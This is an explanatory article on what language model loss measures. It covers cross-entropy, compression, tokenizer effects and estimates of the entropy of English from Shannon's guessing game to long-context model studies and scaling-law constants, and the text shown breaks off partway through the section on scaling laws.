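# What language model loss can and cannot reveal, given the irreducible entropy of text

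## What does a language model's loss measure?

A language model is a computer program that takes the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. The chatbots and coding agents of the 2020s are built on very large language models, which developers train by having them predict enormous quantities of existing writing, one small piece at a time. Loss is the score for those predictions. The higher the probability the model gave to what actually came next, the lower the loss. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower the loss.

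A perfect language model would still have a loss above zero, because text is partly unpredictable even to a reader who knows everything about how people write. Nobody knows exactly how large the unpredictable part is. This mattered mostly to specialists until November 2026, when Pachocki argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should compare their models by loss and let the comparison inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, so what loss measures now has some practical importance.

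### From tokens to a single number

For most language models, a separate program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually get their own token, and rarer words are split into several. Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024), an online tutorial, illustrates this with two sentences about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. It uses GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has about 1.5 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model's tokenizer splits "unicorns" into "unic" and "orns", and "Andes" into "And" and "es". After the words "the unicorns spoke perfect", the model assigned a probability of about 65% to "English", 18% to "Spanish" and 2% to "Latin", and spread the remainder over the rest of the vocabulary.

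The loss on a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 1/2 gives one bit, 1/4 gives two, and every further halving adds another bit. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. In the unicorn passage, the loss on "English" was about 0.6 bits. The loss on the fragment "orns", after "unic", was almost zero because the model had given it a probability of 99.96%. The model had given "spoke" a probability of about one in ten thousand, so the loss was 13 bits.

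The logarithm is there for a reason. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, and such products become absurdly small: about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁰ for these two sentences. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Here the sum is 136.7 nats, or 197.2 bits, over 47 predictions (46 tokens and a marker for the end of the text). Loss is the average:

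loss = −(1/N) × Σ log q(token | all earlier tokens)

where q is the probability the model gave and N is the number of predictions. For GPT-2 on the unicorns it comes to 2.9 nats, or 4.2 bits, per token. Other names for the same quantity are cross-entropy and log-perplexity.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats (or 2 raised to the loss in bits). GPT-2's perplexity on the passage is about 18, which means that its average loss is the same as if it had been choosing among 18 equally likely tokens at every step. A model that had learned nothing and gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 15.6 bits. Perplexity and loss carry the same information, although a change that looks small in one can look large in the other.

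### The floor under the loss

Suppose some context leaves only three possible next tokens. Across all text of the relevant kind, the first follows half the time and the other two follow a quarter of the time each. If a model assigns these probabilities, its loss is one bit half the time and two bits the other half, so its average loss is 1.5 bits, which is the entropy of the next token.

Now take a model that gives the three tokens 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It pays 0.51 bits when the first token comes, 2.32 when the second does and 3.32 when the third does. The true frequencies decide how often each of these happens, so the average is

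0.5 × 0.51 + 0.25 × 2.32 + 0.25 × 3.32 ≈ 1.67 bits.

The extra 0.17 bits come from the model's error. The overconfident model does better than the perfect one half of the time, with a loss of 0.51 bits instead of 1 bit, but its higher loss the other half of the time more than cancels this gain. A model can therefore score below 1.5 bits on a single token, or on a short passage that happens to suit it, but no model can do so on average.

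The general case takes two lines. Write p(x) for the true probability of each possible token x and q(x) for the model's. The expected loss is Σ p(x) × [−log q(x)]. Since −log q(x) equals −log p(x) + log [p(x)/q(x)], the sum splits:

Σ p(x) × [−log q(x)] = Σ p(x) × [−log p(x)] + Σ p(x) × log [p(x)/q(x)]

The left side is the cross-entropy, which is the loss. The first term on the right is the entropy, which does not contain q, so training cannot change it. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is never negative, because the natural logarithm of any positive number y is at most y − 1. Substituting q(x)/p(x) for y and averaging over p shows that Σ p(x) × ln [q(x)/p(x)] is at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x), which is at most zero. The divergence is the negative of the sum on the left of this inequality, so it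 is at least zero. It is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones everywhere.

So loss is the text's entropy plus the model's divergence from the text's distribution. In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the entropy the irreducible part of the loss and the divergence the redundancy.

Real text has billions of contexts, each with its own p. The identity still holds when averaged over all of them, but we no longer know p. As Skeptric points out, a context of more than several words rarely appears twice, so an evaluator cannot count what tends to follow it. Instead, the evaluator scores the one token that followed each context and averages the scores over a large sample. This gives a good estimate of the sum of entropy and error, but not of either one separately. A measured loss of 1.67 bits could equally be an entropy of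 1.5 plus an error of 0.17, or an entropy of 1.0 plus an error of 0.67.

The floor also depends on how much preceding text the predictor sees. Someone who has read a novel up to page 200 is less uncertain about the next word than someone who has seen only the last line, so a longer context lowers the entropy and usually a model's loss too. For this reason, when Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 30 public models in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, they used a context of 1,900 tokens for every model.

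### Prediction as compression

The loss can also be read as the size of a compressed file. A good code gives likely messages short descriptions and unlikely messages long ones. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 that the ideal length for a message is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, which is the quantity the loss adds up.

Arithmetic coding nearly reaches this ideal. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the four-letter string "AIXI". The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. The model in the example gives A a probability of 0.45, so A gets the interval from 0 to 0.45. The encoder divides that interval in the same way among the possible second letters. The letter I has a probability of 0.6 after A, so it gets the piece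 from 0.09 to 0.36. After four letters, the width of the remaining interval equals the probability of the whole string. The encoder then writes a binary fraction just long enough to identify that interval, and a decoder with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the letters. Identifying an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w bits, so the compressed length is the total loss in bits, to within a bit or two. Arithmetic coding with GPT-2 could compress the 231 characters of the unicorn passage to about 25 bytes.

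This is why Pachocki can describe training a language model as training a compressor. It also makes loss easy to compare with the performance of ordinary compression programs. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) measured how many bits three Qwen3 models and the programs gzip and zstd needed per byte of original text. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte.

| | News articles from 2026 | Papal encyclical, May 2026 | *Finnegans Wake* |
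|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.03 | 2.74 | 3.68 |
| zstd | 2.47 | 2.38 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.71 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.87 |

Larger models have lower loss on every text, but the choice of text matters far more than the choice of model. The smallest Qwen3 model has less than half the loss on the news that the largest has on Joyce. In lecture notes for the University of Edinburgh, Alex Lascarides asks students whether a cross-entropy of 5.2 is good. There is no way to tell from that number alone, because it depends on both the model and how easy the text is to predict, so it has to be compared with another loss on the same text.

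The comparison with gzip is unfair as a test of practical compression, because the decoder needs the language model as well as the compressed file, and the model is huge. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, or 1,409% if the model's parameters are included. The model's size does not matter for measuring prediction, except that a large model has room to store text. If it has stored the passage it is tested on, the test measures memory, and the loss can fall below the entropy. To avoid this, Greene chose the news articles and the encyclical, which appeared a year after the models did. Pan and colleagues likewise note that, past a certain level, any further drop in the loss on the training text only reflects memorised randomness, such as which of several phrasings an author happened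 to pick.

The inequality holds on text that the model has not seen. Because the divergence is never negative, the average loss of any model on such text is an upper bound on the text's entropy. In 1992, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues built a model that predicted each word from the two before it, and in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* they reported a bound of 1.75 bits per character. They hoped it would be the first in a series of steadily falling bounds, and it was. But a falling upper bound does not show how far below it the true entropy lies.

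### Comparing models that cut text differently

Loss per token is useless for many comparisons because a token is not a fixed amount of text. One tokenizer may cut a passage into 200 pieces and another into 250. A model using the second tokenizer makes more predictions, each about a smaller piece of text on average, and smaller pieces tend to be easier to predict. In the earlier example, "orns" added almost nothing to GPT-2's total loss but still counted as one of the 47 predictions in the average.

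The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in characters or in bytes, which are the same for everyone. *Byte* here means the unit of computer storage, and an unaccented English letter takes up one. The conversion, as *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives it, is

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss per token in nats ÷ 0.693)

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Take a passage of 1,000 bytes. Model A cuts it into 250 tokens and has a loss of 2.0 nats per token. Model B cuts it into 200 tokens and has a loss of 2.4. Per token, A looks clearly better, with a perplexity of 7.4 against 11.0. But A's total is 500 nats and B's is 480, which works out at 0.72 bits per byte for A and 0.69 for B. B is the better predictor of the passage. (GPT-2's 4.2 bits per token on the unicorns become 0.85 bits per byte.)

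It is easy to average over the wrong unit. Skeptric notes that the documentation of Hugging Face, a widely used library of models, gives a wrong perplexity for GPT-2 on a standard test set because it averages over tokens instead of words. According to Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so any attempt to hold the two companies to a common limit faces the same problem.

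Bits per byte still depends partly on the tokenizer. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) scored untrained models, which give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. On English web text, the untrained model with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best. The scores differ because a tokenizer builds its vocabulary from real text and turns frequent strings into single tokens, so even a uniform guess over that vocabulary favours ordinary writing. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no metric can meet three conditions at once: give its best score only to the true probabilities, give equal scores to equal predictions, and make all untrained models tie. Bits per byte does not meet the last one. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know how much a network has learned, or which tokenizer to use. It matters much less here, because the entropy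 per byte depends only on the text, and the question is how close a tokenizer and a model together come to it.

The byte is also a poor unit for comparing languages. In the standard encoding, a Russian letter takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three. The same content can therefore occupy different numbers of bytes in different scripts, as *Apples to Apples?* (2026) observes, so bits per byte in English and in Hindi are not on the same scale.

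### Which model the loss describes

Developers build a modern AI system in two stages. The first is pretraining, described above, in which the model learns to predict the next token over a vast body of text. This produces the base model. In the second stage, post-training, developers shape how the model uses what it has learned. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn in this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, among other things.

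Published loss figures nearly always describe the base model. As Kaplan stresses, pretraining loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning, so two products with very different abilities can share the same pretraining loss. Measuring the loss again after post-training would not help much, because an assistant can get worse at continuing a random web page without getting worse at anything its users care about. Huang and colleagues leave post-trained models out of their main comparison, arguing that they no longer model arbitrary text, only structured exchanges of queries and responses.

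Within pretraining, loss falls with striking regularity as developers add parameters and data. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to this pattern, typically on small and cheap models, in order to predict the loss of a large one before anybody pays for it. A common form, in the notation of Pan and colleagues, is

loss ≈ (D/D₀)^(−α) + (M/M₀)^(−β) + ε

where D is the amount of training data, M is the size of the model, and the other symbols are constants that come out of the fit. As D and M grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches ε. Researchers often call ε the irreducible loss, the same name that the entropy goes by, although ε comes from extending a curve beyond the models that anyone has trained, and nothing in the fitting procedure forces the two to be equal.

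## How unpredictable is natural text?

Researchers have been estimating the entropy of English since 1951, mostly by measuring how well a predictor (a person, a compression program, or a language model) does on a sample of text, which gives an upper bound. Lower bounds are much harder to establish.

Any such figure also depends on the context length. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon defined a series of entropies, each the average uncertainty about the next letter given a fixed number of preceding letters. He used 27 symbols, the 26 capital letters and the space. If all 27 were equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits. Accounting for their unequal frequencies lowers this to 4.03 bits, knowing one preceding letter lowers it to 3.32, and knowing two lowers it to about 3.1. The entropy rate is the limit of this series as the context grows. Shannon could not calculate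 it from letter counts because he had no frequency tables for sequences longer than three letters.

### Shannon's guessing game

Fluent English speakers know a great deal about the statistics of English, so Shannon used a person's guesses in place of a frequency table. The subject guesses the next letter of an unfamiliar passage until they get it right, then moves on to the following letter with all of the text so far in view. The experimenter records how many guesses each letter took. In one run of 102 symbols, the subject got 79 on the first guess and needed more than five guesses for only eight.

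The list of guess numbers contains all the information in the passage. To show this, Shannon imagined that the guesser had an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. The twin could rebuild the text from the numbers alone, because a 1 means the twin's first guess is right and a 4 means the fourth is. The numbers therefore have the same entropy as the text, and they are much easier to study because most of them are 1.

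For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 passages of 15 letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone, and ran a similar test in which the subject knew 100 preceding letters. With 100 letters known, the subject was right on the first guess 80 times in 100 and on the second guess 7 times. Write q₁ for the share of letters that took one guess, q₂ for the share that took two, and so on. If F is the entropy at that context length, then

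Σ i × (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) × log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ × log₂ qᵢ

A small example shows where the two bounds come from. Suppose the reader needs one guess for 80% of letters, two for 10% and three for 10%. This could happen if one letter always had an 80% chance of coming next and two others had 10% each. The entropy would then be 0.92 bits, the value given by the right-hand formula. It could also happen if 70% of letters were certain and each of the other 30% had three equally likely candidates, since the reader would guess a third of those correctly at the first attempt. The entropy would then be only 0.3 × log₂ 3, or 0.48 bits, the value given by the left-hand formula. Guess numbers alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, because they record the order of the reader's preferences but not their strength.

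With 100 letters of context, Shannon's bounds on the entropy of English were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The upper bound holds no matter how badly the subject guesses. The lower bound assumes ideal guessing, which no human achieves, but Shannon's rough calculations suggested that the formula was loose enough to more than offset the error. The lower bound also applies only to prediction from 100 letters of context, so a later measurement below 0.6 with more context would not contradict it.

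The main weakness of Shannon's experiment was its small sample. His upper bound rises from 2.2 to 2.8 bits per letter as the context grows from five letters to six, then falls to 1.8 at seven, although the true entropy cannot rise with more context. Mahoney recalculated the lower and upper bounds at 100 letters and got 0.65 and 1.24 from the raw counts, but 0.68 and 1.43 after a crude smoothing of the same counts.

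Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, ran Shannon's guessing game online with 683 people and sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They collected 172,954 predictions, compared with Shannon's 1,600, which reportedly all came from his wife. Their lowest directly measured upper bound was 1.41 bits, at about 70 letters of context. They then drew random subsets of their data to see what a smaller experiment would have found. Estimates from samples of 100 sessions ranged from about 1.12 to 1.47 bits and were 0.07 bits too low on average, because a small sample misses rare letters that would raise the entropy. Shannon's estimate of 1.3 bits, which also came from a small sample, may therefore have been too low even for his own subject.

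Ren and colleagues' final estimate is lower, at 1.22 bits. They got it by keeping the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per letter and extrapolating to unlimited context. They had good reason to select the best sessions, since entropy concerns the best possible prediction and many online participants were presumably not trying very hard. But each session pairs a person with a sentence, so the selection also favours easy sentences, and 1.22 bits is probably somewhat too low for the newspaper as a whole.

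### Betting on the next letter

In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King found a way to measure how strongly a reader favors each possible next symbol. Their subjects started with imaginary capital and spread all of it over the 27 possible symbols. The stake on the correct symbol paid 27 to 1, and the rest was lost. The subjects then spread their new total over the possibilities for the following symbol.

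If b is the fraction of the capital on the correct symbol, each step multiplies the capital by 27 × b. After n symbols, the logarithm of the capital is n × log₂ 27 plus the sum of the log₂ b terms. Slides by Dębowski (2018) give the resulting estimate:

log₂ 27 − (1/n) × log₂(final capital ÷ starting capital)

The log₂ 27 terms cancel, which leaves the average of −log₂ b. This is the loss defined in the previous section, with a person's bets in place of a model's probabilities. It is an upper bound for the same reason a model's loss is. Someone who reached 1.25 bits per symbol over 75 symbols would multiply the stake by about 10⁷⁹.

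Twelve people bet on 75 symbols of the Jefferson biography Shannon had used, and according to Ren and colleagues their individual results ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per symbol. Combining their bets as a committee gave 1.25, which Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, treat as the first real improvement on Shannon's method. Two further subjects bet on 220 symbols of a popular psychology book and got 1.26 and 1.30. These samples are very short because betting is laborious. When Ren and colleagues tried the betting version online, most participants gave up before the end, since they had to set odds on 27 symbols every time.

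### Programs as predictors

A program can be tested on far more text than a person can. The 1.75 bits per character that Brown and colleagues reported in 1992 is worse than the human results, but it comes from a test sample of nearly six million characters and covers all 95 printable characters instead of 27. Nearly all of that figure, 1.61 bits, comes from predicting the next word or punctuation mark. Spelling out words missing from the vocabulary adds 0.08, capital letters 0.04 and spacing 0.02. The model looks only two words back, which Brown and colleagues remarked "seems almost moronic" from a linguist's point of view.

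Neural networks later scored better than people. Ren and colleagues cite a result of 1.08 bits per character for Transformer-XL, a 2019 language model, on Wikipedia text reduced to Shannon's 27 symbols. Their own figure for people is 1.22, but they note that the comparison is uneven. The network used several hundred symbols of context, and its score was calculated from its full probabilities, whereas the human score was calculated from guess ranks, which give a looser bound. Large language models followed, and a 2023 compressor called LLMZip was built around one. Greene's 0.60 bits per byte for recent news is no higher than Shannon's lower bound, but the text, the alphabet and the amount of context all differ.

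All of these programs give upper bounds. Han, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space*, tried to estimate the entropy itself, without building a predictor. Their method counts which words follow each context and corrects statistically for words missing from the sample. With three words of context, they got 3.46 bits per word on Google's One Billion Words corpus, while the best model at the time scored about 4.55. At Shannon's average of 5.5 characters per word, including the space, 3.46 bits per word is about 0.63 bits per character.

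The estimate of 3.46 bits per word needs a lot of caution. Han and colleagues prove that reliable estimation requires a sample much longer than S²/log S, where S is the number of distinct states, which for one word of context means distinct words. The corpus has about 740 million words, of which 2.4 million are distinct, so even with one word of context it is several hundred times too short. The problem is far worse with three words of context, because most three-word sequences occur only once or a few times, so whatever followed them looks nearly certain. The much smaller Penn Treebank corpus gave only 1.50 bits per word, and there is no reason to think that its articles are twice as predictable. The estimate seems to fall with less data, which makes 3.46 a poor guide to the irreducible entropy of text.

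### Ten thousand characters of context

Shannon thought that most of the benefit of context came within about 100 letters, although he acknowledged that structure across paragraphs and chapters might lower the entropy further. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) repeated his measurement using language models instead of human guessers, with contexts up to a hundred times as long.

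The study used four models: OLMo 2 1B from the Allen Institute for AI, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained for the study on far less data. The texts came from nine collections, including a large sample of web pages called C4, English Wikipedia, BBC news, stories with their summaries and analyses, and two sets of poems. The study averaged the next-token loss at each token position over tens of thousands of samples, then converted the token positions to characters. The study's term for the result is "code length."

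At 100 characters, the code length on web text lies within Shannon's bounds. It then keeps falling slowly up to around 10,000 characters, the longest context measured. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agree almost perfectly. The fourth, built in-house, does somewhat worse but shows the same pattern over the shorter contexts it can take. Surprisingly, the models disagree most below 100 characters, where spelling and grammar should make prediction easy. Scheibner and colleagues attribute this to training, which minimizes total loss over thousands of tokens, so the first few dozen characters have little effect.

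Poetry has a much higher code length than web pages or Wikipedia, and it seems to reach a real plateau. Scheibner and colleagues measured the poems only up to 2,048 tokens, or about 8,000 characters, so the evidence for a plateau covers a shorter range. They also leave open whether the difference comes from the poems themselves or from how much similar text the models had seen in training.

About half of the slow decline on web text comes from the models becoming almost certain about a larger share of tokens as the context grows, and the other half comes from a slight drop in their uncertainty about the rest. As the home-made model trained, its performance settled quickly at short context lengths but kept improving at long ones. A model therefore learns to use distant context late in training, so a better-trained model might show a steeper decline.

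Scheibner and colleagues infer that English has direct dependencies across nearly 10,000 characters. They argue that if the next character depended only on the last 500, code length would stop falling after 500 characters of context. This is true for an ideal predictor, but a real model's code length also includes the model's error. More context could reduce that error without reducing the entropy, for instance by giving the model more examples of an author's habits. Code length is an upper bound on the entropy, so its fall does not prove that the entropy falls at the same rate or over the same distances.

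Scheibner and colleagues have one piece of evidence that involves no model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance in the text, and calculated how much knowing the first character tells a reader about the second. In web text the amount is tiny but measurable at distances of thousands of characters, and a tenfold increase in distance lowers it by only about a quarter. In Wikipedia it is smaller and drops off faster beyond about 1,000 characters. Distant parts of a page are therefore related, but this may be because both reflect the page's topic, not because one directly affects the other. Scheibner and colleagues consider this alternative, in which a reader keeps getting a better idea of what sort of text it is. They calculate that the entropy left over once the reader knew this would have to be less than half a bit per character.

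Memorisation is another possible cause of the decline, since a model's predictions for a page it has memorised will become more certain as the context grows. The BBC articles help to test this because their dates make it possible to choose ones published after a model's training. Scheibner and colleagues saw the same growth in near-certain tokens in all their collections, so memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

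### Might the entropy rate be zero?

In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg reexamined Shannon's results and proposed that the entropy per character falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of characters of context. The entropy per character would then approach zero as the context grows.

If the uncertainty about the Nth character of a text is proportional to 1/√N, it approaches zero as the text gets longer, but the total over N characters keeps growing in proportion to √N. A text four times as long would contain twice as much information. A reader would always learn more by reading on, but less and less per page.

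Measurements at long context rule out Hilberg's original curve as a description of what models achieve. If entropy fell as 1/√N, as that curve predicts, it would drop tenfold between 100 and 10,000 characters, for example from 1 bit to 0.1. Scheibner and colleagues report a much slower decline than the data at short contexts would suggest. They also find no plateau in web text, so entropy could still approach zero very slowly.

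Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski made the most direct attempt to settle the matter in *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language* (2016). They compressed 20 collections of text in six languages, the largest of 7.8 gigabytes, and recorded how many bits per character the compressed file needed as the amount of text grew. The results depend on the compression program. On simulated coin flips, which have an entropy of exactly one bit each, programs of the zip family stayed well above one bit however much data they had, while a method called PPM nearly reached it. PPM predicts each character from the few before it and adjusts its statistics as it reads. If a program is known to approach the entropy rate eventually, the rate can be estimated by extrapolating its bits per character to unlimited text.

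To do this they fitted the formula

bits per character ≈ exp(A × n^(β−1) + h′)

where n is the length of the text and A, β and h′ are constants that come out of the fit. Since β is less than 1, the term with n vanishes for very long texts and the curve approaches exp(h′). The limits they found were about 20% below the last measured values and clearly above zero. Ren and colleagues quote 1.32 bits per character as the result for newspapers. The exponent β was nearly the same in all six languages, which Takahira and colleagues interpret as a sign that all languages are equally hard to learn to predict.

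Their conclusion that Hilberg's hypothesis is false is too strong. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so their formula cannot produce an entropy rate of zero, whatever the data. It fits better than the alternatives they tried, but a good fit over the measured range is weak evidence about the limit as n grows. Also, n means something different for a compression program than for a trained language model. As Scheibner and colleagues observe, a compression program starts with no knowledge of English and learns it from the file, so its curve reflects both how much of the language it still has to learn and how unpredictable the text is. A trained model has already done most of that learning. This may be why 1.32, the estimated limit for unlimited text, is more than twice what Greene measured for news with a good model.

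The human data don't settle the question either. Ren and colleagues found that a curve approaching zero fits their results up to 70 letters reasonably well, and they do not rule it out. Tanaka-Ishii, who worked on both studies, still calls the question open in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026).

The answer matters little for language models because they have a limited context. A model's loss can only approach the entropy at its context length, which doesn't depend on how entropy behaves as the context grows to infinity.

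### Structure, repetition and machine-written text

Several studies from 2026 ask why text is as predictable as it is. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, look for an explanation in how a text divides into parts. They had a language model split each of 925 Reddit stories into at most four coherent chunks, then split each chunk in the same way, and so on down to single words. The chunk sizes resemble those from a random process that places the dividing lines anywhere with equal probability. With up to four chunks per split, the calculated entropy of that process is about 2.5 nats per token. The loss of Llama 3.3 70B on the same stories was 2.56 nats per token, or roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character.

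The match is striking, and Zhong and colleagues did not choose four to produce it, since four also best fits the chunk sizes. The same method gives two or three chunks for children's stories and six for modern poetry, and the models' losses rise in the same order. Still, the agreement is hard to take literally. If the way a story divides into parts accounted for 2.5 of its 2.56 nats, anyone who knew the divisions would be almost certain of the words. More likely, real divisions are less random than the formula assumes, even though their sizes look similar. Zhong and colleagues warn that small departures from the random process in short chunks could change the entropy, and that their theory leaves out word choice, grammar and knowledge of the world.

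Two other studies compare human writing with text generated by language models. The comparison matters for the floor because web pages, the main source of training data, contain more and more generated text. Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, asked 18 models for essays on topics such as countries, apples and mammals, and reports 0.57 to 0.62 bits per word for the essays, 0.72 for written American English and 1.26 for transcribed speech. The absolute values cannot be right. At 5.5 characters per word, 0.72 bits per word would be 0.13 bits per character, far below any other estimate here. The method uses at most six symbols of context and extrapolates. Scharringhausen acknowledges that the samples are too small even for that, and two of the results are below zero, which is impossible for an entropy. Essays written to one template are plausibly more repetitive than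 a varied human corpus, but these figures are not good evidence for it.

Tanaka-Ishii counts repeated sequences instead. The word "banana" has five two-letter sequences but only three different ones (*ba*, *an* and *na*), so two are repeats. In a whole novel, the number of repeats at each length shows how quickly the variety of sequences grows as they get longer. Tanaka-Ishii compared 100 long stories from each of four OpenAI models with human-written books of matching length. The growth rate was stable on average across the human books. In the models' stories it increased from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and both GPT-5 and its smaller version were clearly above the human level. On this measure the newer models reuse earlier material less than human novelists do, the opposite of what Scharringhausen's result would suggest. The method does not give an entropy rate, because over the lengths Tanaka-Ishii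 could study, it cannot distinguish steady growth in information from growth that gradually slows. The comparison does suggest that text from a language model is a poor substitute for human text in measuring how predictable people are.

### Many floors

The table converts the main estimates to bits per character, except Greene's, which is in bits per byte. The two units are almost the same for English text.

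| Estimate | Text and context | Bits per character | Type of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | Jefferson biography, 27 symbols, 100 letters | 0.6 to 1.3 | Lower and upper bounds |
| Cover and King | Same book, 27 symbols, up to 75 letters | 1.25 | Upper bound from combined bets |
| Brown and colleagues | Prose printed in 1961, 95 symbols, two words | 1.75 | Upper bound |
| Takahira and colleagues | Newspapers, unlimited length | 1.32 | Extrapolation |
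| Han and colleagues | One Billion Words, three words | about 0.6 | Direct estimate, probably too low |
| Ren and colleagues | *Wall Street Journal*, 27 symbols, about 70 letters | 1.41 | Upper bound |
| Ren and colleagues, best sessions | Same newspaper, unlimited context | 1.22 | Extrapolated upper bound |
| Transformer-XL | Wikipedia, 27 symbols, several hundred symbols | 1.08 | Upper bound |
| Zhong and colleagues | Reddit stories | 0.9 to 1.2 | Upper bound, if the model had not memorised the stories |
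| Greene | News from 2026, all characters | 0.60 | Upper bound |

Better predictors explain part of the decline, but the rows also describe different quantities, so they are not a series of improving measurements of one number.

Genre alone makes a large difference to how predictable text is. Shannon noticed that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were harder to guess than ordinary literary prose. When eight people played his guessing game with four books in 1998, the upper bounds on entropy ranged from 1.62 to 3.00 bits. Takahira and colleagues found different entropy rates for different sources within one language, and they acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that a language is a single random process with one entropy rate.

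A text's entropy per symbol depends partly on the alphabet used. The spaces in English are almost completely predictable from the letters, so including them adds characters but hardly any information. Shannon calculated that this lowers the entropy per symbol by 18%. A text with 1.0 bits per symbol when spaces are counted has about 1.2 when they are not.

Predictability also depends on what the reader already knows. Ren and colleagues could not stop their participants from looking up the sentences online, and anyone who found the article would have had no uncertainty left. The same sentence is hard to predict for a general reader, easier for a financial journalist and trivial for someone who has the article open. "The entropy of English" therefore needs a specified body of text and a specified reader. For a language model, the body of text is whatever its developer measures the loss on, usually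 a mixture of sources such as web pages, books and code, and the lowest achievable loss changes when the developer changes that mixture.

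## Does the constant in a scaling law measure the entropy of text?

The constant in a scaling law, or fitted floor, helps to predict the losses of future models, but there is little reason to think that it equals the entropy of text. Measured losses give only upper bounds on the entropy, while the constant seems to offer an estimate of the entropy itself. People often quote its best-known value, 1.69 nats per token, as the entropy of text.

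### Power laws with no floor

The first widely used formulas had no constant at all. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters. With plenty of data, the loss in nats per token followed

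loss ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and token positions. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. Similar laws held for the amount of data and of computation.

Taken literally, the formula implies that a large enough model would predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening in their results, but noted that the trend must eventually level off because language has non-zero entropy.

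Kaplan and colleagues also guessed where their scaling laws would break down. Their results implied that a developer with more computation should use most of it on a larger model and only a little on more data. But the loss can't fall faster than the supply of data allows. By their figures, the data-limited loss falls as computation to the power −0.03, while the loss predicted from computation alone falls as computation to the power −0.05. The second starts higher and falls faster, so the two must cross, and one of the laws must fail by then. They put the crossing at roughly a trillion parameters and 1.7 nats per token, but warned that its position was highly uncertain. They conjectured that a model at this point would have extracted all the reliable information in the text, which would make 1.7 nats per token a rough estimate of the entropy.

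Later work undermined the conjecture. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that data should grow as fast as model size, or roughly as the square root of computation. Putting this into the same data law gives a data-limited loss that falls as computation to the power −0.048. The two lines are then almost parallel, and the point where they cross has no clear meaning. It is probably a coincidence that 1.7 is close to the 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues obtained by other means.

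### Reading the constant as entropy

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added a constant:

loss ≈ L∞ + (x₀ ÷ x)^α

Here x is the model's size or the computation used to train it. They interpreted L∞ as the entropy of the data and the shrinking term as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between data and model. This interpretation assumes, as they stated, that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could match the true distribution exactly.

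Most of their experiments used images, video and computer-generated mathematics problems. These allow a simple check, because a floor set by the data should be the same whether x is model size or computation. The two fits gave 3.12 and 3.13 nats per token for images of 8 × 8 pixels, and 1.01 and 0.95 for video. For mathematics they gave 0.28 and 0.14. This twofold difference may come from a training setting that affects short and long runs differently.

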